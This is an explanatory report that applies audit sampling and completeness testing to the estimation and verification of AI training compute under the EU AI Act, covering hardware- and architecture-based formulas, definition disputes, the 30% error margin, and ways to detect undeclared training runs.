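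A sample of 15 may be reasonable if strong controls and other tests provide the rest of the assurance, but this depends on how accurately the auditor estimates that other assurance. In its *Thematic Review* (2023) of seven firms, Britain's FRC found that some audit teams had claimed more assurance from other work than they had obtained, and so tested too few items to support their conclusions. They usually recorded little or no reason for the claim.

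The firms' formulas gave similar sample sizes, so they were not the problem. The FRC entered the same scenario into all seven firms' calculators and got samples of 71 to 79 items. The scenario had £31.5 million of records, performance materiality of £1.2 million, significant risk and no assurance from other sources. The 3/*p* rule gives 3 × 31.5 ÷ 1.2, which rounds up to 79.

Adding confidence levels from different kinds of evidence overstates the combined confidence. An illustration in the FRC's review shows 60% confidence from tests of controls and 30% from a sample, which an auditor might add to reach a required 90%. But these levels leave risks of 40% and 70%, so under the audit risk model the combined risk is 40% × 70% = 28%, not the 10% that 90% confidence allows.

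Auditors also make mistakes when selecting items and evaluating results. The FRC found teams that had entered "random" in the calculator and then picked items haphazardly. One expert in the survey by Christensen and colleagues said that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. In the manufacturer's case, that would mean ignoring F's $20,000. Another expert said that most auditors cannot recalculate a projection by hand.

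Some firms also cap their samples at a fixed size, whatever the formula requires. The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS) regularly finds such caps on its monitoring visits, according to its *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*, although large firms generally no longer allow them. Capping the manufacturer's receivables sample at 40 would raise the risk of incorrect acceptance from 5% to about 37%.

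### Testing every item

Software can now compare every invoice in a ledger with its shipping record and payment, so sampling can seem outdated. Finding an error that affects one item in a thousand takes a sample of almost 3,000, and a computer may be able to check the whole ledger at lower cost. Testing every item also eliminates sampling risk. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) accepts that such tests may produce more persuasive evidence than manual ones, and that readers may therefore come to expect more from reasonable assurance. It also notes that the objective of an audit has not changed.

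Non-sampling risk remains. Suppose 5% of the wholesaler's invoices are wrong, but the auditor's test detects only four in five of the errors in the invoices checked. Each draw then has a 4% chance of exposing an error, and the chance that 59 draws expose none rises from 5% to 9%. A larger sample would reduce that chance, but if the test cannot detect a certain kind of error, the auditor will miss it even after checking all 1,000 invoices. For example, if a manager invents a sale and forges the shipping record, the invoice will pass every automated match.

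The test also depends on the company's data. The IAASB reports that inspectors have found auditors who don't consistently check whether the data going into these tools is reliable, whether the tools work as designed, and whether their output serves the purpose of the test. Auditors may also be unable to tell how some AI tools reached their results.

Testing every item can still lead to sampling. If the software flags 2,000 of 100,000 invoices, most of the mismatches may be harmless timing differences, but someone has to check. An auditor who checks only some of the 2,000 faces sampling risk within that group. Some regulators worried that earlier IAASB guidance let auditors set aside a long list of exceptions and take an ordinary sample instead, and objected that auditors cannot "unsee" what the software has shown them.

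Standard-setters are still adapting the rules. In June 2024 the PCAOB adopted amendments on using technology to analyse electronic records (SEC, 2024). In August 2026 the IAASB proposed revisions to three core standards on audit evidence, and comments are open until 15 December (IAASB, 2026, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*). The FRC found in 2023 that sampling was still prevalent at the largest British firms despite the new tools.

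Measurement faults are the clearest case in which testing more items does not help. If a warehouse scale reads 3% heavy, an auditor who weighs a random sample of pallets will overstate the total weight by 3% on average, and one who weighs every pallet will still overstate it by 3%. The auditor needs a second scale or some other way to measure the first one's error.

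## How a training compute figure is estimated and how far it can be wrong

Developers calculate training compute from other quantities, such as how many chips they used or how much text they trained on, rather than measuring it directly, so the total is an estimate even after training has finished. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe two ways to do the calculation and let developers choose either, or another method entirely. Because the two methods start from different records, one could in principle serve as a check on the other.

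### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

*C = N × L × H × U*

*C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran, in seconds, and *H* is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. *U* is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

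One of the European Commission's examples is an unnamed language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, the total is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The chip-hours came from the model's published description, but the Commission had to assume the 50% utilisation.

Utilisation is usually the least reliable of the four inputs. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. Across that range, the same 370,000 chip-hours could yield from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

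The choice of peak speed can also cause errors, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. A developer who trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed would therefore report about half the true total. If a chip ran both formats at once and the developer can't separate them in the logs, Erben and colleagues recommend using the higher peak speed, so that any error is an overcount.

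### Counting from the model

The architecture-based method doesn't need chip records. For many language models, it comes down to this approximation:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the developer ran through the model during training.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to improve the prediction, takes about four. Two of them carry the error back through the model's layers, and the other two calculate how the parameter should change. If the developer freezes a parameter so that training can't alter it, those last two aren't needed and the 6 becomes a 4.

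A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them on each token, so *P* should include only the active parameters. A model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fifteen times as much and well over the EU threshold. The European Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token.

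The formula also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with others in the same text. Attention takes more computation per token as texts get longer. The Commission's guidelines allow the formula if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens the model can read at once. This test seems to be misworded, since any model with a billion parameters would pass it at any realistic text length. More usefully, Erben and colleagues advise switching to a more detailed formula if most of the training uses texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

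### One model, both ways

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 16,384 H100 chips. The table applies both methods to the model. The 70 days and the utilisation rates are assumptions for illustration.

| Method | Inputs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula, 6*PD* | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
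| Detailed architecture count | As above, plus the extra cost of long texts | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 20% utilisation | 16,384 chips for 70 days | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 40% utilisation | 16,384 chips for 70 days | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 60% utilisation | 16,384 chips for 70 days | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |

Erben and colleagues report the first two totals and consider the gap of about 6% small. Only about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts (131,000 tokens), and most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. Llama is over the EU threshold on every row, so the choice of method doesn't affect its legal status. But if the simple formula gave 9.9 × 10²⁴ for a model with the same mix of texts, just under the threshold, a detailed count would give about 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is over it.

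The 40% row agrees well with the simple formula, but only because the assumptions were chosen to be plausible for this model. A developer's own figures can agree for a worse reason. The usual measure of utilisation compares the number of tokens the system processed per second with the most it could have processed at peak speed. In symbols, it is the operations the model needed per second, 6*PD* ÷ *L*, divided by the peak speed of all the chips, *N* × *H*. Putting that into the hardware formula gives:

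*N × L × H × (6PD ÷ L) ÷ (N × H) = 6PD*

If a developer calculates utilisation from the token count, the number of chips and the training time cancel out when that figure is used in the hardware estimate. The two methods will then always agree, even if the token count is wrong. An independent check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as activity counters on the chips or the electricity they used.

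A reading from the chips has a different problem, because it includes work that may not count under the law. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again. Recalculating all of them amounts to a second forward pass, which raises the number of operations per parameter by a third, from six to eight. The Commission excludes these extra operations from the total.

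### Four kinds of error

A compute figure can be wrong for four different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The developer counts the wrong activities | Leaving out the cost of generating private training data |
| Estimation | The formula or an input is only approximate | Ignoring attention, or guessing utilisation |
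| Recording | Someone logs or copies an input wrongly | Entering the size of the dataset instead of the tokens processed |
| Forecast | Training doesn't go to plan | Extending the run by 5% |

Better measurement reduces estimation error but not definition error, because an engineer with perfect logs would still have to decide which operations to count.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes compute that directly updates the parameters. It also includes compute spent generating synthetic data (data produced by a model) if that data isn't publicly accessible. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the best ones.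 If a developer builds a model by merging or reusing the parameters of other models, the compute used to train those parameters counts too.

The guidelines exclude several other activities:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests
- experiments that help only through what people learn from them, including failed ones
- training a parent model whose knowledge the developer transfers to the new model, a technique called distillation
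- training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score the new model's answers
- recomputing activations to save memory

Developers use this broad definition when checking a model against the 10²⁵ threshold. For the lower, indicative threshold of 10²³, they count only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A single model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

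Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They would count a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating ordinary synthetic data does neither, and a developer can store the data and use it to train other models, much like text written by people. They add that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it, and that counting this compute could treat a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. These are good practical objections, but recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, as they acknowledge, and the Commission could hardly have ignored that.

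Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, go further than the Commission and would count everything a developer spends to produce the final system, including recomputation, discarded training branches and the training of parent models. They worry mainly about distillation, in which a developer could train a very large model, use its outputs to train a cheaper one and report only the second. They say this happened with DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of the stronger model that helped train it. They praised the Commission's draft guidelines because they counted parent models, but the final version excludes those models.

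The differences are large enough to determine a model's legal status. In the hypothetical case below, a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters. An older model of the same size generates 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes two operations per parameter for each token, instead of the six needed for training.

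| Activity | FLOP | Commission | JRC study | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 13 trillion ordinary tokens | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating 10 trillion synthetic tokens | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training on the best 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded training branches | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| Training the older model | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
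| **Total** | | **1.04 × 10²⁵** | **8.4 × 10²⁴** | **1.44 × 10²⁵** |

Based on the same records, this model is over the EU threshold under the Commission's rules and 16% below it under the JRC study's. The Commission's rules also have an obvious gap, because if the developer published its synthetic data, the compute used to generate it would apparently no longer count and the total would fall to 8.4 × 10²⁴. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released in roughly the six months before the project began.

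Merging models can produce even bigger differences. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the compute of the largest model, 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. The Commission's rule on reused weights seems to require counting all ten, for a total of 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues accept that a developer could exploit their approach to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence that anyone has done this.

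Sources also disagree about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't penalised for them. Erben and colleagues oppose judging techniques by their purpose because safety training can also make a model more capable. The Commission does not exempt safety training that updates the model's parameters.

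The American state laws are much less detailed. California's SB 53 counts compute used for later modifications, including reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether to count synthetic data, discarded samples or recomputed activations. The law therefore lacks what accountants call suitable criteria for judging a figure just below 10²⁶ operations.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. Developers use it heavily for models that reason through problems step by step. By one estimate that Erben and colleagues cite, about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, went to training after the main run. They say they probably wouldn't have predicted such a large share a year earlier. If a developer left out that 20%, it would report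 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations for a model that actually took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The 6*PD* formula can badly undercount compute when a model generates its own training data. If a model writes eight answers to each question and the developer trains it on two of them, the model generates four tokens for every token used in training. For each token used in training, generation then takes eight operations per parameter and training takes six, so the formula counts only 6 of the 14. The gap was larger for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from 2017. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹.

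Under the JRC study's test, these answers count because they depend on the current state of the model. All of them, even those the developer discards, probably also count under the Commission's guidelines as private synthetic data. But the guidelines' instructions for estimating compute don't mention reinforcement learning. They exclude the compute used to train a reward model but don't say whether to count the compute used to run it, which could be substantial if the reward model is large and scores every answer. Erben and colleagues say they lack the technical details to give definitive guidance on reasoning-focused training.

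### How large estimation errors are

When developers disclose enough information to use both methods, the two estimates are usually fairly close. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work by Sevilla and colleagues, who found that the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses.

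These comparisons show only how far two estimates differ from each other. Both could be wrong by the same amount if a developer has overstated both its chips' utilisation and its token count, or understated both.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators combine them into one figure. Their study's main text uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the estimates' product. The annex uses the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. For estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.19 × 10²⁵, which differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10²⁴, so the choice of average would decide whether this model is over the threshold. Averaging is also hard to justify when the methods differ for a known reason. If the hardware estimate is higher because it includes the compute used to recompute activations,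 the developer should subtract that compute instead of averaging the estimates.

The 6 in the formula can itself be wrong for unusual designs. BitNet models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers, and Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 could fall to about 0.16. But they reached this figure by comparing energy use, and an operation that uses less electricity still counts as one operation under a law based on the number of operations.

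The JRC study proposes a much wider limit for detecting dishonest reports. Under this proposal, the regulator would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between a developer's two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A gap that size is a reasonable sign of serious trouble because it would be hard to explain innocently. But the limit is far too loose to test accuracy, since a developer could omit half its compute from one estimate and remain well within it.

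Erben and colleagues aren't very worried about smaller errors and would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of total compute. That allowance is about twenty times the headroom of a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 1% below a threshold of 10²⁵.

### Mistakes in the records

Recording errors can be much larger than estimation errors, but rechecking the inputs will often catch them. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on a dataset of 61 billion tokens and went through it 164 times, so *D* is about 10 trillion tokens. Entering the size of the dataset as *D* instead would understate the training compute by a factor of 164.

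Small errors are easier to miss. For that same model, 6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion is 1.56 × 10²³, but the Commission's annex gives 1.5 × 10²³. In three of its eight examples, the annex rounds down where ordinary rounding would round up. The largest of these differences is about 4%, which is harmless in an illustration but four times the gap between a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and the 10²⁵ threshold.

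Large training runs also produce a great many records. Erben and colleagues say that with 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes. They therefore suggest that regulators accept system-wide averages instead of a log for each chip. This would make reports manageable, but an auditor can't sample individual records from an average. The regulator would need a right to see the underlying logs when an average looked doubtful.

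### Estimates made before training ends

The guidelines ask developers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run, so the estimate is partly a prediction of what the developers will do. A developer might plan to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens, which would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model is still improving at the end and the developer extends the run by 5%, the total becomes 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

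Forecasts become more accurate as training approaches. Erben and colleagues describe very high uncertainty 3 to 12 months beforehand, when the developer is still planning its data centre capacity. Small-scale experiments in the last few weeks give better estimates, and by about two weeks before training the developer has usually settled the design and committed the chips. Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the Commission at that point. The architecture-based method is more convenient for forecasts because the developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens but can only predict utilisation.

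Forecast error should disappear once training is over, but it isn't always clear when that is. The Commission treats everything the developer later does to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update after release can add to the total. Erben and colleagues guess that one stage of Llama 3.1 405B's fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as its main run. Adding 1% to a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would bring it just under the 10²⁵ threshold, and adding slightly more would put it over.

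### What the 30% margin says

The European Commission allows any estimation method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so if a provider reports 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total should be between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁵. If the margin were 30% of the true total instead, the same report would be acceptable for any true total from about 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁵.

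The margin applies to the error the developer expects, so a developer who honestly and reasonably expected to be within 30% has apparently followed the guidelines even if the figure later turns out to be 40% too low. To show that this expectation was reasonable, the developer must document its method, its assumptions and their uncertainties. It must also describe its approach and any approximations when it notifies the Commission.

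The Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates can be hard to obtain, for example before training is complete. That reason applies well to estimation and forecast errors but poorly to definition errors, because a developer who leaves out private synthetic data has measured the wrong thing. The guidelines don't explicitly exclude definition errors, though, and the word "overall" could support reading the margin as covering them. The guidelines also don't reduce the margin once training is over, when the developer should know much more.

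A 30% margin is not especially generous, because current methods can produce larger errors. If two estimates differ by the average factor of 1.4 and the developer reports the lower one when the higher one is right, the error is 40% of the reported figure. But the margin is wide for models reported just below the EU threshold, since with a 30% error the true total could be over the threshold for any report above about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

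The margin appears only in the guidelines, which aren't legally binding; the Act's threshold is "greater than" 10²⁵. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. It repeats the threshold but gives no further advice on estimating compute. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes separate answers from the AI Office, which says it has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them now that it can impose fines. Developers and officials may therefore privately settle many questions about what compute to count, case by case, before any court considers them.

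## Finding compute that was left out of the records

Even if a developer and the Commission agree on exactly what to count, the developer's records may leave some of it out. Auditors more often look for overstatement, because companies usually want to appear to own more than they do. If the manufacturer invents $1.5 million of customer debts, those debts are in the ledger, so monetary-unit sampling can select them. A developer just below a compute threshold gains by leaving something out. An auditor who samples its training records can't select a run that is missing from them, however large the sample.

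In auditing, completeness is the claim that the records include everything they should. To test it, auditors have to start from evidence outside those records.

### Unrecorded debts

Companies have a reason to understate what they owe, so auditors usually test completeness on debts. A missing electricity bill of $0.4 million was enough to put the manufacturer in breach of its loan covenant. The auditor could compare every bill on the manufacturer's year-end list with the supplier's invoice, find them all genuine and correct, and still miss the electricity bill.

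The auditor therefore reverses the test, starting from a source that should include the missing item and looking for that item in the records. The PCAOB gives the example of sampling payments made after year-end. If the manufacturer paid the power company $0.4 million on 20 January, the auditor reads the bill, sees that it covers December, and checks whether the amount was on the list of debts at 31 December. To find unrecorded sales, the PCAOB suggests starting from shipping documents.

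| The auditor starts from | And looks for a match in | Errors this can find |
|---|---|---|
| The list of unpaid bills | Suppliers' invoices | Invented or inflated debts |
| Payments after year-end | The list of unpaid bills | Missing bills that the company has since paid |
| Suppliers' statements | The list of unpaid bills | Missing bills, paid or not, from known suppliers |
| Goods-received notes | The list of unpaid bills | Deliveries that nobody entered as a debt |

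Auditors combine these sources because each has gaps. Later payments won't reveal a bill that is still unpaid when the auditor finishes. A supplier's statement lists unpaid bills too, but the auditor has to know that the supplier exists. Goods-received notes, which warehouse staff fill in when a delivery arrives, can reveal a purchase before the supplier bills for it, but there is no such note for electricity.

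A document's reliability also depends on who wrote it. A supplier wants to be paid, so it has good reason to list the debt, whereas the company's own staff write the goods-received notes. In the French headcount study, payroll records were the more reliable source for a similar reason.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A hidden training run has to use chips, and somebody has to buy or rent them and pay for their electricity. The natural unit for a completeness test is therefore the chip-hour, one chip available for one hour. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the industry already bills in chip-hours and that these leave several physical traces, so there may be many ways to count them. An auditor could build the total from hardware inventories and cloud invoices, then check it against electricity use. The next step is to account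 for all of it:

*Capacity = declared run + other declared uses + idle time + unexplained remainder*

Suppose a developer reports 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model. The developer had 5,000 chips for 100 days, which is 12 million chip-hours. During training, each chip averaged 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, about 42% of an H100's peak.

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training run | 6.6 million |
| Serving customers | 3.0 million |
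| Experiments | 1.2 million |
| Idle time | 0.9 million |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.3 million |
| **Capacity** | **12.0 million** |

The remainder is only 2.5% of capacity, but at training speed those 0.3 million chip-hours could produce 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times the model's headroom. To rule out that the model crossed the threshold, the auditor would need a remainder below about 67,000 chip-hours, which is 0.6% of capacity, or about 13 hours of work by the whole cluster. If the developer had reported 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, crossing the threshold would have taken about 4.7 million hidden chip-hours, so a remainder of 0.3 million would not be a concern.

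*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the argument a data centre operator would make from such a table, which is that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation to have occurred. That argument requires the other chip-hours to be verified, not just labelled. Crashed jobs and sloppy labels can produce a remainder even if the developer hid nothing, and a developer that wanted to hide a run could label it as experiments or idle time and show no remainder. The auditor therefore has to test every line of the table.

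Electricity use is a good test of whether chips reported as idle really were. Suppose a chip draws 0.7 kilowatts when working and 0.1 when idle. The 0.9 million idle chip-hours should then use 90 megawatt-hours, but they would use 630 if the chips were secretly training. A meter should reveal a difference that large, but it could miss a smaller omission. The whole cluster should use about 7,860 megawatt-hours over the 100 days, so a meter that reads 1% low could conceal about 130,000 chip-hours of training on supposedly idle chips, or 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is twice the headroom.

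### How much work fits in a chip-hour

The declared run is harder to check, because the same operations can take more or fewer hours. Baker and colleagues put chip utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software. They say there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with sensors attached. If the declared run reached 50% utilisation instead of 42%, it took only about 5.6 million chip-hours, and the developer could have used the other million chip-hours for something else.

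One solution in Baker and colleagues is to assume that the developer trained efficiently:

*Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × highest plausible utilisation)*

If the auditor took 50% as the highest plausible utilisation, it would accept only 5.6 million chip-hours for the declared run, and the unexplained remainder would rise from 0.3 million to about 1.3 million. This prevents a dishonest developer from exaggerating how long its run took, but an honest developer that only managed 42% would also have to explain 1.3 million hours. Baker and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest assuming a utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, and giving slower ones technical help to reach it. That could reduce false alarms about very large hidden runs, but it seems unlikely to bring the uncertainty down to 1%.

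Another option is to estimate operations from power use, multiplying the energy the chips consumed by the operations they perform per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the type of calculation, the chip's clock speed and its temperature. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Even the weather could therefore shift the estimate by more than the gap between a model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a threshold of 10²⁵.

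Measurements of this kind also include recomputed activations, which the Commission excludes. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeat some calculations. A developer could also use a gap of that size to hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, unless the auditor limits how much recomputation it can claim.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss partial re-running. The developer keeps its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and an inspector repeats short segments of training in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the declared run probably happened as described. This could provide strong evidence while using far less compute than repeating the whole run. But an inspector can only re-run what the developer has declared, so the method is like checking listed debts against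 invoices.

### What cloud companies know

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose records are then the closest thing to a supplier's statement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what these companies already collect. For billing, they record which hardware a customer rented and for how long, and customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter these records. For maintenance, they track power use and the traffic between machines. They normally can't see the customer's code or data.

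A cloud company can use the hardware-based method to calculate a customer's "compute budget", the total operations the rented chips could have performed, from the billing records and an assumed utilisation. Activity counters on the chips can give a more precise figure. Both figures are upper limits on the compute used in any one training run, because the customer may have used some of the rented hours for other work.

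An upper limit on compute can show that a developer stayed below a threshold, but not that it exceeded one. If the budget is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer can't have trained a model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips alone, provided the assumed utilisation is high enough. The developer with 12 million chip-hours has a budget of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at its training speed, so its invoices can't show whether the model used 9.9 × 10²⁴ or 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

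In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues list this kind of data as an option for regulators, but they also describe obstacles to using it. The records are less useful if the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or are the same firm, as with Google. A customer can also split its training across several cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or would have to enforce EU law abroad.

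Given these difficulties, the study suggests a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies for the data as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer, but a dishonest one that also had an account with a second cloud company would presumably ask only the first for data.

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies record the speed of rented hardware as well as total operations, to help detect training runs split between companies. A customer that trains part of a model with one company and then moves to the next may stay below the operations threshold at each, but would still need an unusually fast cluster every time.

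When a developer owns its data centres, there is no outside invoice for chip-hours. Erben and colleagues suggest that the regulator could estimate compute itself from the energy used in training, which the AI Act already requires developers to document. But the energy figure would normally come from the developer too. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own figures can't detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware. A developer that left a run out of its training log could also leave the run's chips and electricity out of its other records, and all three records would still agree.

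### Chips missing from the inventory

The capacity figure can also be incomplete. If an affiliate of the developer rents another 1,000 chips, those chips won't be counted in the 12 million chip-hours, but they could push the model over the threshold with less than three days of training. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the known ones, because checking the known chips, however carefully, won't reveal the others.

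Erben and colleagues discuss two ways to look for unrecorded compute. Cloud companies could be required to identify large customers and the people who ultimately own them, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This might connect an affiliate to the developer. Regulators could also keep a map of large computing clusters, using public announcements, disclosures from chip sellers and satellite images, the last only as a last resort against firms they already suspect.

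Such a map could miss important clusters if its minimum size were set too high. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The 5,000 chips in the example have about a twentieth of that speed, yet they could train a model to the EU threshold in under two months.

The study also mentions protecting employees who report violations, and leaves the regulator to decide whether existing EU law protects them well enough. Such reports could help because an engineer may know about an undeclared run that doesn't appear on any invoice the regulator has seen. The study also describes inferring compute from a model's performance. This could expose a model that is far too capable for its reported compute, but scaling laws are much too imprecise to find a 1% omission.

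### Inspecting chips at random

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the first detailed systems for finding undeclared training. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would have to match each fingerprint to a training record that could have produced it. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and check for tampering. One chip with an unexplained fingerprint would be enough to expose an undeclared run.

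Chip inspections are much better suited to finding a secret frontier model than a small omission from a declared one. Shavit calculated how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. For an owner of 100,000 chips, catching a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take 771 inspections a year, while catching a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) would take about 24,300, because it leaves evidence on far fewer chips. By the same formula, the 5,000-chip cluster would need just under 40 inspections a year to catch 10²⁵ FLOP of forbidden training, but about 3,800 to catch 10²³.

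The inspections also depend on a register of who owns which chips. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might never locate some of them. An inspector choosing from the register can't pick a chip that isn't on it, which is the same problem the auditor has with the list of debts. Shavit would solve this by tracking chips from the few factories that make them. Erben and colleagues think a comprehensive system could be highly effective, but say the technology isn't available yet and would take a concerted global effort.

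Shavit compares the scheme to a financial audit, in which a refusal to cooperate would itself suggest guilt. The comparison goes a little too far, because an auditor who can't get enough evidence would normally disclaim an opinion, not conclude that the accounts are false.

### Recognising training from outside

More recently, researchers have tried to determine what a chip is doing without seeing the code or data. Their methods could help the auditor test whether the 3.0 million chip-hours in the "serving customers" line went to customers. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that sorted AI tasks with 95% accuracy, but warn that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

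In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine signals that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, catching 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. It was much less reliable against the hardest kinds of disguised training when it had not been trained on similar disguises.

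If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the hours spent serving customers, the error would be about 92,000 chip-hours, more than the 67,000 that would put the model over the threshold. The error may be smaller in practice, because the 3.06% rate applies to 30-second windows and an auditor could judge a days-long job from thousands of them. The result also depends on true readings from the chips. An operator that controls the software could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari say the counters would need protection from tampering.

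In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around a chip's power cables instead of relying on the chip's own readings. They could tell training, other AI work and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They tested a single Nvidia H200 and models with at most 21 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method would work across a large cluster. An inspector would also need physical access to the chips.

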